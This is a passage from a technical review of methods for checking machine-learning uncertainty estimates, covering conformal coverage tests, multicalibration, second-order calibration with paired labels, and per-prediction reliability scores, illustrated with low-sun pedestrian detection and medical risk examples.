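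Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, train a similar classifier but average |h(x) − (1 − α)| over the test cases, treating the predicted coverage as if it were the true one. They also report shortfalls and excesses separately, which is useful for safety because only shortfalls are dangerous. (ERT can be split in the same way.) But their index is not a lower bound, because any noise in h(x) moves it away from 1 − α and makes even perfect prediction sets appear somewhat flawed. They also average over several random splits of the data, retraining the predictor each time, so the result describes a training method more than the particular predictor that goes into a car. They acknowledge that learning the coverage function can be as hard as learning the whole distribution of outcomes.

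### Guarantees for most inputs or neighbourhoods

Marginal coverage alone implies a weak guarantee about individual inputs. Colombo (2026) proves in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* that if marginal coverage is 1 − α, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. For example, if marginal coverage is 95%, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of 50% or more. The bound still allows coverage to be zero for up to 5% of inputs.

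Colombo gets a better bound when coverage varies little between inputs. If V is the variance of coverage, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have a coverage of 1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ) or more. With V = 0.01, the bound rises from 50% to 65%. However, V is hard to estimate. Colombo estimates coverage at each input from its nearest neighbours, using about eight for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs. With so few neighbours, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.006, and the measured values were 0.007 to 0.008. Overestimating V makes the bound more cautious, but it also makes comparisons between methods hard to trust. The formal guarantee also needs a known limit on the estimate's error at every input, which data can't provide without further assumptions.

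Engineers can get a stronger guarantee by dividing the input space into parts in advance and running conformal prediction separately in each, so that each part has its own threshold and coverage guarantee. Marques and Berenson (2026) do this in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* for a simulated robot that predicts its own motion. They use a decision tree to divide situations by speed, control input and camera image, then set the threshold for each branch with separate data. The robot can then use wide prediction regions on ice and narrow ones on dry ground, even in a place it has never visited. Within each branch, the guarantee still holds only on average.

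Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, propose a guarantee for neighbourhoods that engineers don't have to list. Imagine drawing an input at random and taking all the inputs within a certain distance of it. Let a(B) be the miss rate in this neighbourhood B, which is the probability that the set misses the outcome for a random case in B. Their method guarantees that

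(mean of a(B)^k)^(1/k) ≤ α,

where the mean is over randomly drawn neighbourhoods. (The full version also allows smooth weights, so that nearer inputs count for more.) With k = 1, this limits only the average miss rate. Larger values of k penalise high miss rates more heavily, and in the limit every neighbourhood would have to meet the target. The share of neighbourhoods with a miss rate of ε or more is at most (α/ε)^k. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, that is 50% with k = 1, 25% with k = 2 and 12.5% with k = 3.

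Lee and Ren control a(B)² with only one outcome per input by assigning two calibration cases to each random neighbourhood. If both cases fall inside it, the chance that the sets miss both outcomes is a(B)². The method then picks the smallest threshold for which the average of these double misses, plus a correction for limited data, is at most α².

The method therefore controls the miss rate around a random point, which may differ from the miss rate at a user's own input. Smaller neighbourhoods would bring the two rates closer, but two random cases rarely fall in the same small neighbourhood. If each neighbourhood holds a share μ of all cases, the correction term implies that the method needs roughly 2/(μα)² calibration cases before it gives finite intervals. With α = 0.1, that is 20,000 cases if each neighbourhood holds a tenth of the data, and 2 million if each holds a hundredth.

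### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies a similar idea to probabilities. It requires calibration within every group in a large class of overlapping groups. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, gives the example of all the groups of patients that a small decision tree can describe. There are far too many of these groups to list, and recalibrating one can spoil the calibration of another that overlaps with it.

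*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error of a predictor q as

max over groups g of Σ_v | E[ g(x) × 1{q(x) = v} × (v − y) ] |,

where g(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and the sum runs over all the values v that the predictor gives. This is the ordinary calibration error within a group, multiplied by the group's share of the population.

The basic algorithm corrects one group at a time:

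1. Start with any predictor.
2. Search for a group and a predicted value v such that the average outcome among members with that prediction differs from v by more than a tolerance.
3. Move the prediction for those members to the average outcome.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

The corrections have to stop eventually, because each one lowers the mean Brier score by μγ², where μ is the share of all cases it affects and γ is how far off the predictions for those cases were on average, and the score can't go below zero. Starting from a score of 0.25, there can be at most 2,500 corrections that each affect at least 1% of cases and fix an average error of at least 0.1. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) proves that an algorithm of this type stops after finitely many rounds. Its analysis uses a separate portion of the data for each search, because repeated searches of the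 same data would eventually find differences due to chance.

In the braking example, the classifier gave all 10,000 frames a probability of 0.004. If "low sun" is one of the groups, the search finds that 30 of its 100 frames contain a pedestrian and raises the probability there to 0.30. It then lowers the probability in the clear frames to about 0.001. The car now brakes in the low-sun frames, although the overall calibration error is zero both before and after the correction.

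Multicalibration needs more data than calibration. To get the error below ε, ordinary calibration takes on the order of 1/ε² cases, because predicting the average rate for everyone is enough. The 2026 paper shows that multicalibration takes on the order of 1/ε³ cases if the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, even slowly. For ε = 0.01, that means 1 million cases instead of 10,000. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they show only how the requirement grows. For a short, fixed list of groups, 1/ε² is still enough.

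For very large classes of groups, the number of cases needed also depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the groups can divide up in every possible way. Okoroafor shows that about 1/ε³ + d/ε² cases are enough if an algorithm can go through an adequate sample of the class. An algorithm that can only use a standard learning routine to find the most suspicious group may need about d/ε³ cases.

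Okoroafor proves that checking someone else's predictor, as a regulator might want to do, can be computationally harder than building a new one. For some classes of groups, even approximating the multicalibration error of a given predictor is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. A stricter version of the error, which can use a different group for each predicted value, is easier to estimate.

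### Outcomes that an auditor can't tell apart

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, interpret multicalibration in a way that doesn't require anyone to know the true probabilities. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with outcomes attached, either the real ones or fakes drawn at random according to the program's predictions. The program passes if no test from a chosen class gives a positive result noticeably more often on one kind of file than on the other.

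How hard it is to pass depends on what the board can see:

- With only the files and outcomes, passing is closely related to a weaker property than multicalibration: the average prediction has to be right in each group.
- If the board also sees the prediction for each patient, passing is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, with the groups corresponding to the board's tests.
- The board may also be allowed to ask the program about other patients, for example to see how the prediction changes with age.
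- At the highest level, the board can read the program's code.

Dwork and colleagues show that a program of moderate size can always pass the tests at the lower two levels, but they prove under plausible assumptions that passing at the upper two may require a program vastly more complex than the tests. They take this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query a risk-prediction program instead of giving them only its past predictions.

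A program can pass even when its individual probabilities are wrong. Like the rain forecast of 0.5, a program that gives every patient 0.5 can be wrong about all of them and still pass if no feasible computation on the files can separate those who will survive from those who will die. Its developer can argue that nobody with the same files and computing power could have found the mistake. This is a reasonable standard for judging a developer, but it depends on what the files contain and which tests the board can run. Gopalan and Hu likewise note that data and computing power limit which subgroups anyone can include.

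### Which test would find the low-sun scenes?

In the earlier perception example, the system's stated confidence of 0.99 matches its accuracy except in low sun, where it is right only half the time. A test set of 10,000 scenes contains about ten with low sun, and the system gets about five of them wrong.

If someone has labelled those ten scenes as low sun, finding the failure is easy. A system that was really right 99% of the time would make three or more mistakes in ten scenes only about once in 9,000 tests, while this system would make that many in about 95% of tests. Engineers could therefore check a hundred such groups and still expect few false alarms. *CUBICS* (2026) takes roughly this approach to safety assurance. It divides the operational design domain (the conditions in which a system is meant to work) into situations and defines a separate safety contract for each component in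 each situation. This would help here only if low sun is one of the situations.

Checking coverage by cluster would almost certainly miss the failure. With ten clusters of about 1,000 scenes each, putting all the low-sun scenes in one cluster would lower its coverage from 0.990 to 0.985, only about one and a half standard errors. Worst-case slabs have the same problem if each slab must hold at least a tenth of the cases, as in Braun and colleagues' experiments.

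The excess-risk test might detect the low-sun mistakes, but the classifier would have to learn the pattern from about four of them among more than 80 mistakes in its training data. That seems unlikely from raw pixels, but quite possible if its inputs include the height of the sun or a measure of glare. Even then, the total would rise by only 0.0005, and small errors in the classifier's predictions for ordinary scenes could easily hide this. Engineers should therefore look at the scenes with the lowest predicted coverage as well as the total. If the classifier picks out just the ten low-sun scenes, five mistakes among them are far more than chance would produce. Engineers could then collect more low-sun scenes and test them as a named group.

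Multicalibration weights each group by its size, so the low-sun scenes add only about 0.0005 to the error. A predictor with a guaranteed error of 0.01 could therefore leave them uncorrected. By the 1/ε³ rule, lowering the guaranteed error below 0.0005 for a rich class of groups would take billions of cases. Lee and Ren's guarantee is just as impractical for neighbourhoods this small, because with α = 0.01 it would need about 20 billion calibration cases. For rare conditions, knowing which conditions to check is far more useful than a general guarantee.

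All of these methods also assume that the test data resemble the conditions in operation. Marques and Berenson note that their robot must drive over some ice before it can learn that icy roads make its predictions less certain. If a car's test drives all took place around midday, none of the 10,000 scenes would have low sun, and a system whose uncertainty estimates are unreliable only in low sun would pass every test.

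## Can a model's estimate of its own ignorance be checked?

Engineers can only test conditions they have data for, so it would help if a model could flag inputs that its training data covers poorly. Some estimators try to do this with a second-order prediction, which is a distribution over the possible values of p(x) instead of a single probability. A wider distribution indicates more uncertainty about p(x). Ordinary test data has only one label per input, which isn't enough to show whether the width is right. A second, independent label for each input makes a check possible, but only for groups of inputs, and many safety-critical outcomes happen only once, so a second label can't be collected.

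### Splitting the uncertainty

An ensemble gives a second-order prediction if we treat each network's output as one possible value of p(x). Monte Carlo dropout does the same with repeated passes through one network. For two classes, an evidential network outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which act like counts of imaginary past cases. The mean probability is m = a/(a + b) and the variance is v = m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Raising a and b from 1 to 50 each leaves the mean at 0.5 but reduces the variance from 0.083 to 0.0025.

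A yes-or-no outcome with probability m has variance m(1 − m). This splits into two parts:

m(1 − m) = mean of p(1 − p) + v,

where p ranges over the values in the second-order prediction. The mean of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part, and v is the epistemic part. Many researchers use entropy instead, as do Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. The total is then H(m), the aleatoric part is the mean of H(p), and the epistemic part is the difference between them.

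For the earlier example of two ensembles with the same average output, the formulas give:

| Outputs | Variance: total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Entropy: total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.250 | 0.020 | 0.230 | 0.693 | 0.098 | 0.595 |

These formulas describe only the model's output, and the split they give can be wrong. The correct split isn't obvious, because the true p(x) at one input is a single number with no spread. Ahdritz and colleagues trace epistemic uncertainty to the model's failure to distinguish between inputs. On this view, the correct v is the variance of p(x) among the inputs that get the same prediction. Calculating it directly would require p(x) for each of those inputs, but a label is only a 0 or a 1.

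### Why ordinary training is not enough

A classifier can learn accurate probabilities by minimising a proper scoring rule on labelled examples. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) show in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the same isn't true of second-order predictors, which output a distribution over class probabilities. The losses proposed for training them don't reward a model for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

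A short calculation shows the difficulty. Let L(Q, y) be the loss for predicting the distribution Q when the label is y. If a model can't distinguish between the inputs in some group, and their average true probability is c, its expected loss on the group is

c × L(Q, 1) + (1 − c) × L(Q, 0).

Only the average of the true probabilities affects the best Q, so the best Q is the same for a group in which every p(x) is 0.5 as for a group in which half are 0 and half are 1. But the correct variance is 0 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so no choice of L can give the right variance for both.

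If the loss is the Brier score of the mean, every spread with the same mean does equally well. Other losses favour a particular wrong answer. The Brier score averaged over Q equals (m − y)² + v, where m and v are the mean and variance of Q. For any given mean, this is lowest when v is zero, so training favours a distribution that represents exact knowledge of p(x). Developers can add a penalty for narrow distributions, as they commonly do for evidential networks, but the spread then depends partly on the weight of the penalty. A heavier penalty produces a higher estimate of ignorance from the same data.

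*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) credits this paper and a follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, with proving that many such methods don't reward faithful reports. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) also cites *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* for showing that evidential networks can't achieve some of the behaviour expected of them, and says the general conclusion is that they are unsuitable for measuring epistemic uncertainty. That seems fair if the size of the uncertainty matters, but an evidential score could still be useful for ranking likely errors.

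Bayesian methods avoid the problem in one sense, because their spread comes from a prior and the data rather than a loss. However, Ahdritz and colleagues point out that the usual guarantee for these methods assumes the model can represent the true p(x). This assumption is often difficult or impossible to test.

### Errors that all the networks share

Ensembles have a different weakness. Hoarau describes an argument by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, who split a prediction's error at one input into bias and variance, as in the earlier formula for refitted medical models. An ensemble's spread can reflect only the variance, so they call popular methods of this kind "fundamentally incomplete".

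If every network in an ensemble is too simple to represent the effect of glare, they may all make the same mistake in low sun. More networks or more training data of the same kind would not help, and the extra data could make the networks agree more closely on the wrong answer. Johnson and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data where p(x) varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. Given a large training set, both an ensemble and a Gaussian process became confident in the region where they had failed to fit the rapid variation. An evidential network gave high uncertainty elsewhere, where its predictions were good.

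### Two labels for the same input

Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. It gives many scans a probability of 0.5. In one possible world, all of these scans are ambiguous and p(x) is 0.5 for each. In another, half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, but the model can't tell them apart. If each scan has one label, half of the labels are positive in both worlds, however many scans there are.

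Now suppose two doctors label each scan independently:

| | Every p(x) is 0.5 | Half are 0, half are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First label is positive | 50% | 50% |
| Both labels are positive | 25% | 50% |
| The two labels agree | 50% | 100% |
| Variance of p(x) | 0 | 0.25 |

Ten pairs of labels are nearly enough to distinguish a group of ambiguous scans from a group of clear ones, since ten agreements in a row would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance if every scan had a true probability of 0.5. More generally, the chance that both labels are positive at x is p(x)², so the variance of p(x) in a group is the share of pairs with two positive labels minus m², where m is the group's mean p(x). If half the scans had a true probability of 0.2 and half 0.8, the labels would agree 68% of the time and the variance would be 0.09.

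A model is second-order calibrated if, among all the inputs with the same prediction, p(x) has the stated mean and the stated variance. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of labels. They train a network to predict the first label, and then to predict the second after seeing the first. If the probability of a positive label is q₁ before seeing the first label and q₂ after seeing that it was positive, then

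v = q₁(q₂ − q₁).

The first label doesn't help with the ambiguous scans, so v is zero. For the mixed scans, it raises the probability from 0.5 to 1, so v = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The researchers compare this to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it.

Paired labels also remove the unknown noise floor. If the two labels are independent, the expected value of (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) is (p − q)², without the noise term in the Brier score. This product is therefore an unbiased but extremely noisy estimate of the squared error at that input.

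The earlier impossibility proofs also no longer apply, because in a frozen world the second label would always match the first, which makes such a world detectable. Johnson and colleagues use held-out pairs to construct a range around the model's probability that contains p(x) for at least a chosen share of randomly drawn inputs, such as 95%, without making assumptions about how p(x) behaves. Their illustration used a million pairs.

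Comparing stated probabilities with single outcomes could not show whether the perception system that always states 0.99 often failed in low sun or was equally reliable in every scene. A second outcome for each scene could help distinguish these cases. Suppose testers could somehow obtain two independent outcomes for each of 40,000 scenes. They would expect the system to be wrong both times in about 14 scenes if it often failed in low sun, and in about four if it was equally reliable everywhere. About ten of the 14 would be low-sun scenes, so the test would also suggest that failures were concentrated there.

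But two labels per patient give only the mean and variance of p(x). A group where half the patients have a risk of 0.2 and half have a risk of 0.8 has the same mean and variance as a group where 18% have a risk of 0, 18% have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0.5. A doctor who treats only patients whose risk is above 0.9 should treat nobody in the first group and 18% of the second. Telling these two groups apart takes four labels per patient.

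Ahdritz and colleagues show that k labels per input give the first k moments of the distribution of p(x), and that the whole distribution can be recovered as k grows. Their guarantee requires about 4,000 label pairs with two classes, or 33,000 with ten, to estimate the distribution of pairs in one group to within a distance of 0.05 with 95% confidence. With ten labels per input and ten classes, it requires about 51 million inputs in each group. Fewer inputs may be enough, but given these figures, two labels per input often seem to be the practical choice.

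### Results on photographs

Johnson and colleagues tested several estimators on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that at least 50 people each labelled. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each label, so the researchers could compare the stated variance with the actual squared error. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each photograph. All figures are sums over the classes:

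| Method | Stated variance | Actual squared error | Stated variance (harder) | Actual squared error (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Network with a Gaussian-process output | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Same network type, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

On the harder version, the ensemble's error nearly tripled, but its estimated variance didn't change and its ordinary calibration error stayed at about 0.03. An engineer couldn't have detected the problem from either number. The network trained on pairs gave nearly correct estimates both times and was as accurate as the ordinary version. The other methods were trained on the same two labels per photograph, but as separate examples, so the difference comes from how the method used the labels.

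To check that overestimates and underestimates of variance weren't cancelling out, the researchers also sorted the predictions into 100 bins by predicted variance and compared the variance with the squared error in each bin. On the original photographs, the average gap was 0.009 for the pair-trained network, 0.039 for the ensemble and 0.377 for the evidential network.

Ahdritz and colleagues used the same photographs but started with an ordinary trained network. They divided its predictions into 100 groups by class and confidence, then used half of the photographs to learn how people's labels varied in each group. Their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as they used more labels per photograph, and using more than two clearly helped. The photographs with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual but easy for people to label, such as those of objects seen from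 odd angles. Those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurry or ambiguous, although annotators had also disagreed, for no obvious reason, about one of a cat in someone's hands.

Pairs can also help a system avoid unsafe actions. In another experiment by Johnson and colleagues, a model learned to cross a simulated frozen lake by imitating experts who always knew which patch was unsafe. That patch was visible to the model only half the time. When it was hidden, plain imitation sometimes produced a path across it, but a filter based on predicted pairs rejected the risky paths and chose safe ones.

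### How many pairs does a check need?

A model rarely predicts exactly the same mean and variance for two inputs, so a tester has to pool inputs with similar predictions. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) shows that without further structure, the worst-case error of the estimate need not shrink as data accumulate. To solve this, the paper adds a little random noise to the model's predicted mean and variance. The noise blends neighbouring predictions, so the true mean and variance of p(x) change smoothly from one prediction to the next, and a polynomial can approximate them.

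With n pairs, the error in estimating second-order calibration is then at most proportional to (log n)^1.5/√n. They also prove that no method can do better than 1/√n in the worst case. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes four times as many pairs, as it does for ordinary calibration in this setting. But the guarantee covers only the noisy predictor, so engineers would have to deploy that version and accept that its outputs vary slightly for the same input.

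The proven bound is also meaningless for 20,000 pairs and the smaller of the two noise levels in the experiments, because the formula requires a polynomial with about 2.6 million terms. The researchers used a simpler version with 169 terms, which worked well on simulated data. They trained 20 networks on the same 24 examples, and the ensemble's variance had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true variance of p(x). Recalibrating with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and cut the second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

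The size of the variance can matter as well as the ranking. In a simulated clinic, all the borderline patients had a predicted probability near 0.5. For some, the true probability was about 0.5, but others had a hidden subtype that put it near 0.12 or 0.88. Referring a patient with a hidden subtype to specialists had a benefit of about 0.29, minus 0.06 for the referral itself. The uncorrected variance ranked these patients first but was too small, so it put the benefit at only 0.12. A clinic that referred everyone with a positive estimated net benefit would still have chosen correctly, but one that required an estimated net benefit above about 0.06 would have referred almost nobody.

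Ciosek and colleagues also used real labels from 20 crowd workers on each of 300 items about the weather. The task was to find items on which two new workers would disagree. Among the 5% of items ranked highest, second-order recalibration found 46 disagreements per 100 items, compared with 31 for the best method that corrected only the mean. But they had constructed the model's scores so that neither was informative alone. The result shows that the second label can matter a great deal, but not how often it does for a real model.

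### Can ordinary labels check the spread after all?

Hoarau proposes a test called epistemic calibration that needs only one label per input. The test groups inputs for which a model gives the same second-order prediction, with mean m and variance v, and computes r, the share of positive outcomes in each group. The model is epistemically calibrated if r = m for every group. Hoarau proves that this is equivalent to requiring that probabilities drawn from each prediction have a mean squared distance from r equal to v, which seems to test the spread directly.

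The proof also shows why this doesn't test the spread. The mean squared distance is

mean of (r − φ)² = (r − m)² + v.

This equals v exactly when r = m, whatever v is. Any spread therefore passes if the mean is right. For the X-rays, one model could assign probability 1 to p(x) = 0.5, and another could assign probability 0.5 each to p(x) = 0 and p(x) = 1. Both would pass in both worlds, although their variances differ by 0.25 and only one can be right in each world. Doubling every network's distance from the ensemble's mean wouldn't affect the result either, as long as the outputs stayed between 0 and 1.

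Epistemic calibration is still stricter than ordinary calibration. An ensemble might be underconfident when its networks agree and overconfident when they disagree, and the two errors could cancel among inputs with the same mean. Epistemic calibration would expose these errors because it checks inputs where the networks agree separately from those where they disagree. But it checks the mean probability, which doesn't justify Hoarau's description of it as a test of whether the stated epistemic uncertainty is trustworthy.

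To measure the error, Hoarau uses a clustering algorithm to gather inputs for which all the networks give similar outputs. The expected epistemic calibration error is

EECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean over networks of (acc(b) − conf_h(b))² − trust(b)|,

where acc(b) is the share of positive outcomes in cluster b, conf_h(b) is network h's average probability there and trust(b) is the average stated variance. With exact groups, this would reduce to the squared gap between r and m. With real clusters, it can be positive even when every mean is right. Suppose two networks output 0.4 and 0.6 for one input, and 0.6 and 0.4 for another. If the true probability is 0.5 for both and they share a cluster, each network's average matches the expected frequency, but the average variance is 0.01, so the error is 0.01.

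In simulations with known probabilities, the error behaved as expected. For a random forest, it fell from 0.07 with ten training examples to 0.007 with more than 50. Hoarau then divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "truck or not". The EECE was at most 0.01 for ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout but about 0.04 for a random forest. If wrong means were the only cause of the forest's EECE, its typical gap between r and m would be about 0.2, but its ordinary calibration error was at most 0.04. The scatter of its individual trees within clusters probably explains much of the EECE.

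A Bayesian logistic regression came second to last among the methods designed for this kind of test. Its error was close to zero on nine tasks but 0.24 on trucks, so a single failed fit seems a more likely cause than Hoarau's explanation, that the method can't model complex data.

### Where a second label exists

Several people can label the same photograph or X-ray, and a laboratory can measure the same blood sample twice. Ahdritz and colleagues also mention training a small model to imitate a large one, since engineers can sample as many answers as they like from the large model. But some inputs have only one outcome, such as whether a patient survives five years or whether a pedestrian is in a particular crossing at a particular moment. A second photograph of the crossing is a new input with the same outcome, so it doesn't provide a second label.

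Human labels can also record what people perceive, when safety depends on what is actually there. If low sun hides a pedestrian completely, every annotator may label the frame "clear". A model trained on their labels could then correctly report a variance near zero for its prediction of what people would say, even though the chance of a pedestrian is 0.30. Engineers need labels from a source that can detect what the camera can't, such as a second sensor. But such a source gives only the actual outcome of each scene, and checking it again gives the same outcome.

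The labels also have to be independent. Suppose every scan in a group is ambiguous, but the second doctor sees the first doctor's report and copies it 80% of the time. The labels agree 90% of the time instead of 50%, and the estimated variance is 0.20 instead of 0. The hospital might then spend money on a better model even though the problem is that the scans are ambiguous.

Even with perfect pairs, the check averages over all the inputs that get the same prediction. Johnson and colleagues note that their guarantee applies to a random input, not a fixed one. If a second-order calibrated model outputs a variance of 0.0005, then p(x) is within 0.1 of the predicted probability for at least 95% of the inputs with that prediction, but a particular patient could be among the rest. And when the model outputs a correct variance of 0.25 for an X-ray, the doctor learns that the scan has a clear answer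 the model can't determine, but not whether the bone needs a cast.

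## How is one prediction assessed while the system is running?

While a system is running, the correct answer for the current input arrives later or never. An operator or monitoring program has only the input, the model, its output, and sometimes the training data or another source of information about the scene. They can use these to calculate a score that should be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, recommend checking each new output this way and rejecting it if it seems unreliable. The score describes a single input, but engineers can only find out how well it predicts errors by testing it on many labelled cases.

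### Deciding when to withhold an answer

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its uncertainty score is below a threshold. Otherwise it hands the case to a person or takes a safer action. If a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as handing over, the system should hand over whenever the chance of error is above 0.02. This rule works only if the probability is correct. If the score only ranks cases, engineers have to choose the threshold from test results.

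They can do this with a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate on the cases the system answers (the risk) against the share of cases it answers (the coverage). Coverage means something different for prediction sets. Another common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

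A high AUROC doesn't rule out confident errors. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 10,000 predictions. The score ranks 95 of them as more uncertain than every correct prediction, but ranks the other five as the most certain predictions of all. The AUROC is 0.95, and the risk-coverage curve looks like this:

| Share of cases answered | Errors among the answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 of 10,000 | 1% |
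| 99% | 5 of 9,900 | 0.05% |
| 50% | 5 of 5,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5 of 100 | 5% |

Withholding the most uncertain 1% of answers removes nearly all the errors, leaving five. A stricter threshold removes only correct answers, so the error rate rises among the answers still given. If all five errors come from low sun behind a crossing, the only threshold that protects pedestrians there is one that withholds every answer.

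### Refitting without retraining

One possible score is how much the prediction would change if the model had learned from different data. The heart-attack researchers measured this by building their model again many times, which is often too slow for a large network. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, approximate the refits using a single trained model. Their method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), works as follows:

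1. For each of the n training examples, compute the gradient of its loss, which describes how the loss on that example changes as the model's parameters change. Put these gradients in the columns of a matrix L.
2. Compute the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters θ.
3. Draw n training examples at random, allowing repeats, and count how often each one appears. Call the list of counts w, and let w₀ be a list of ones.
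4. Estimate the parameters that training on this sample would have produced: θ* = θ − H⁻¹L(w − w₀).
5. Predict the new input's outcome with θ*. Repeat the last three steps many times and use the spread of the predictions as the score.

For example, suppose a model is a single number fitted by least squares to 10, 12 and 17. The best fit is their mean, 13. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients are 3, 1 and −4, and H is 3. If the random sample contains 10 twice, 12 once and 17 not at all, w − w₀ is (1, 0, −1). The formula then gives 13 − (3 + 4)/3 = 10.67, which is exactly the mean of 10, 10 and 12. For a neural network the formula is only approximate, and it becomes less accurate as the refitted parameters move further from the originals.

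Schulam and Saria show that, for a large training set, the variance of the predictions at x is approximately

Σ r_i² × k(x, x_i), summed over the training examples.

With a squared loss, r_i is the model's error on training example i. The factor k(x, x_i) measures how similar x and x_i are, where inputs are similar if the same changes in the model's parameters would affect both outputs. The score is therefore high when the model fitted similar training examples badly. One weakness is that if a network reproduces every training value exactly, all the r_i are zero, so the formula gives zero uncertainty for every input, even those far from the training data.

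RUE was tested on eight regression datasets, using small networks with 50 hidden units. For most datasets and error tolerances, it detected large errors better than three other methods that work on an already trained model. But on data from a power plant, every method had an AUROC below 0.56, barely better than guessing. This may be due to the data rather than the methods, because if the noise is the same for every input, even the correct standard deviation can't rank the errors.

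Deep ensembles had a better negative log-likelihood than RUE on all eight datasets, but the comparison is rough because Schulam and Saria took the ensembles' results from an earlier paper. RUE also takes a lot of computing resources for large models, since the Hessian of a network with 10 million parameters has 100 trillion entries. Schulam and Saria suggested that approximations might avoid this but left them for future work. Like other refitting methods, RUE can't detect an error that the model would make whichever resampled dataset it was trained on.

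### Looking for similar training cases

Saria and Subbaswamy give two principles for auditing a prediction: the new input should be close to training examples (the density principle), and the model should have been accurate on those examples (the local fit principle). RUE combines the two, using the model's own measure of similarity. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, use only the training data, so their scores are the same for every model trained on it. They check whether the nearby examples share a label, not whether the model predicted them correctly.

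Their first component, P_o, estimates the probability that the new input is an outlier. They compare the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example with the same distance for each training example. In an example with ten training points and k = 2, the distance for the new input is 0.286, which is larger than for nine of the ten, a fraction of 0.9. An expert has guessed that about 20% of the data are outliers, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so they treat the share that are not outliers as a normal variable with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1. P_o is 0.84, the probability that this share is below 0.9.

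The second component, P_u, is higher when the neighbours' labels are mixed. Shahbazi and Asudeh combine the components into two warnings:

- strong distrust = P_o × P_u
- weak distrust = P_o + P_u − P_o × P_u

If P_u were 0.2 in the example, strong distrust would be 0.17 and weak distrust 0.87. Strong distrust flags inputs that fail both checks, while weak distrust also flags inputs that fail only one. In the researchers' tests, models did worse on inputs with higher distrust. These scores also have the advantage of coming with a reason. For example, a judge who ignores a prediction about a defendant could point out that the training data contained hardly anyone similar.

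However, these numbers aren't probabilities of error. If the expert had guessed 10% outliers instead of 20%, P_o would have been 0.50 instead of 0.84 for the same input and the same data. The formulas also treat the two components as independent, which is doubtful because both depend on the same neighbours.

A prediction can also be right when its input is far from the data. Shahbazi and Asudeh show a simulated classifier with two such inputs, one of which it classifies correctly by luck. A wrong prediction with low warnings may be more dangerous. For example, two camera frames can be very close pixel by pixel even though only one contains a distant pedestrian. The frame with the pedestrian would then have many near neighbours, all labelled "clear", and both warnings would be low.

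### Disagreement and local variability

Several models can also check one another, although an ensemble's spread misses errors that all its members share. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use an ensemble to decide which predictions a person should review. For a yes-or-no question, their score is

c(x) = |m − ½| − s.

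The score is |m − ½| − s, where m is the ensemble's average probability and |m − ½| is the ensemble margin. The term s is the average change in the individual models' outputs after a small random change to the input's internal representation. Cases with low scores go to a reviewer. If m is 0.9 and s is 0.05, the score is 0.35. If m is 0.9 and s is 0.30, the score is 0.10. With a threshold of 0.25, only the second case would go to a reviewer.

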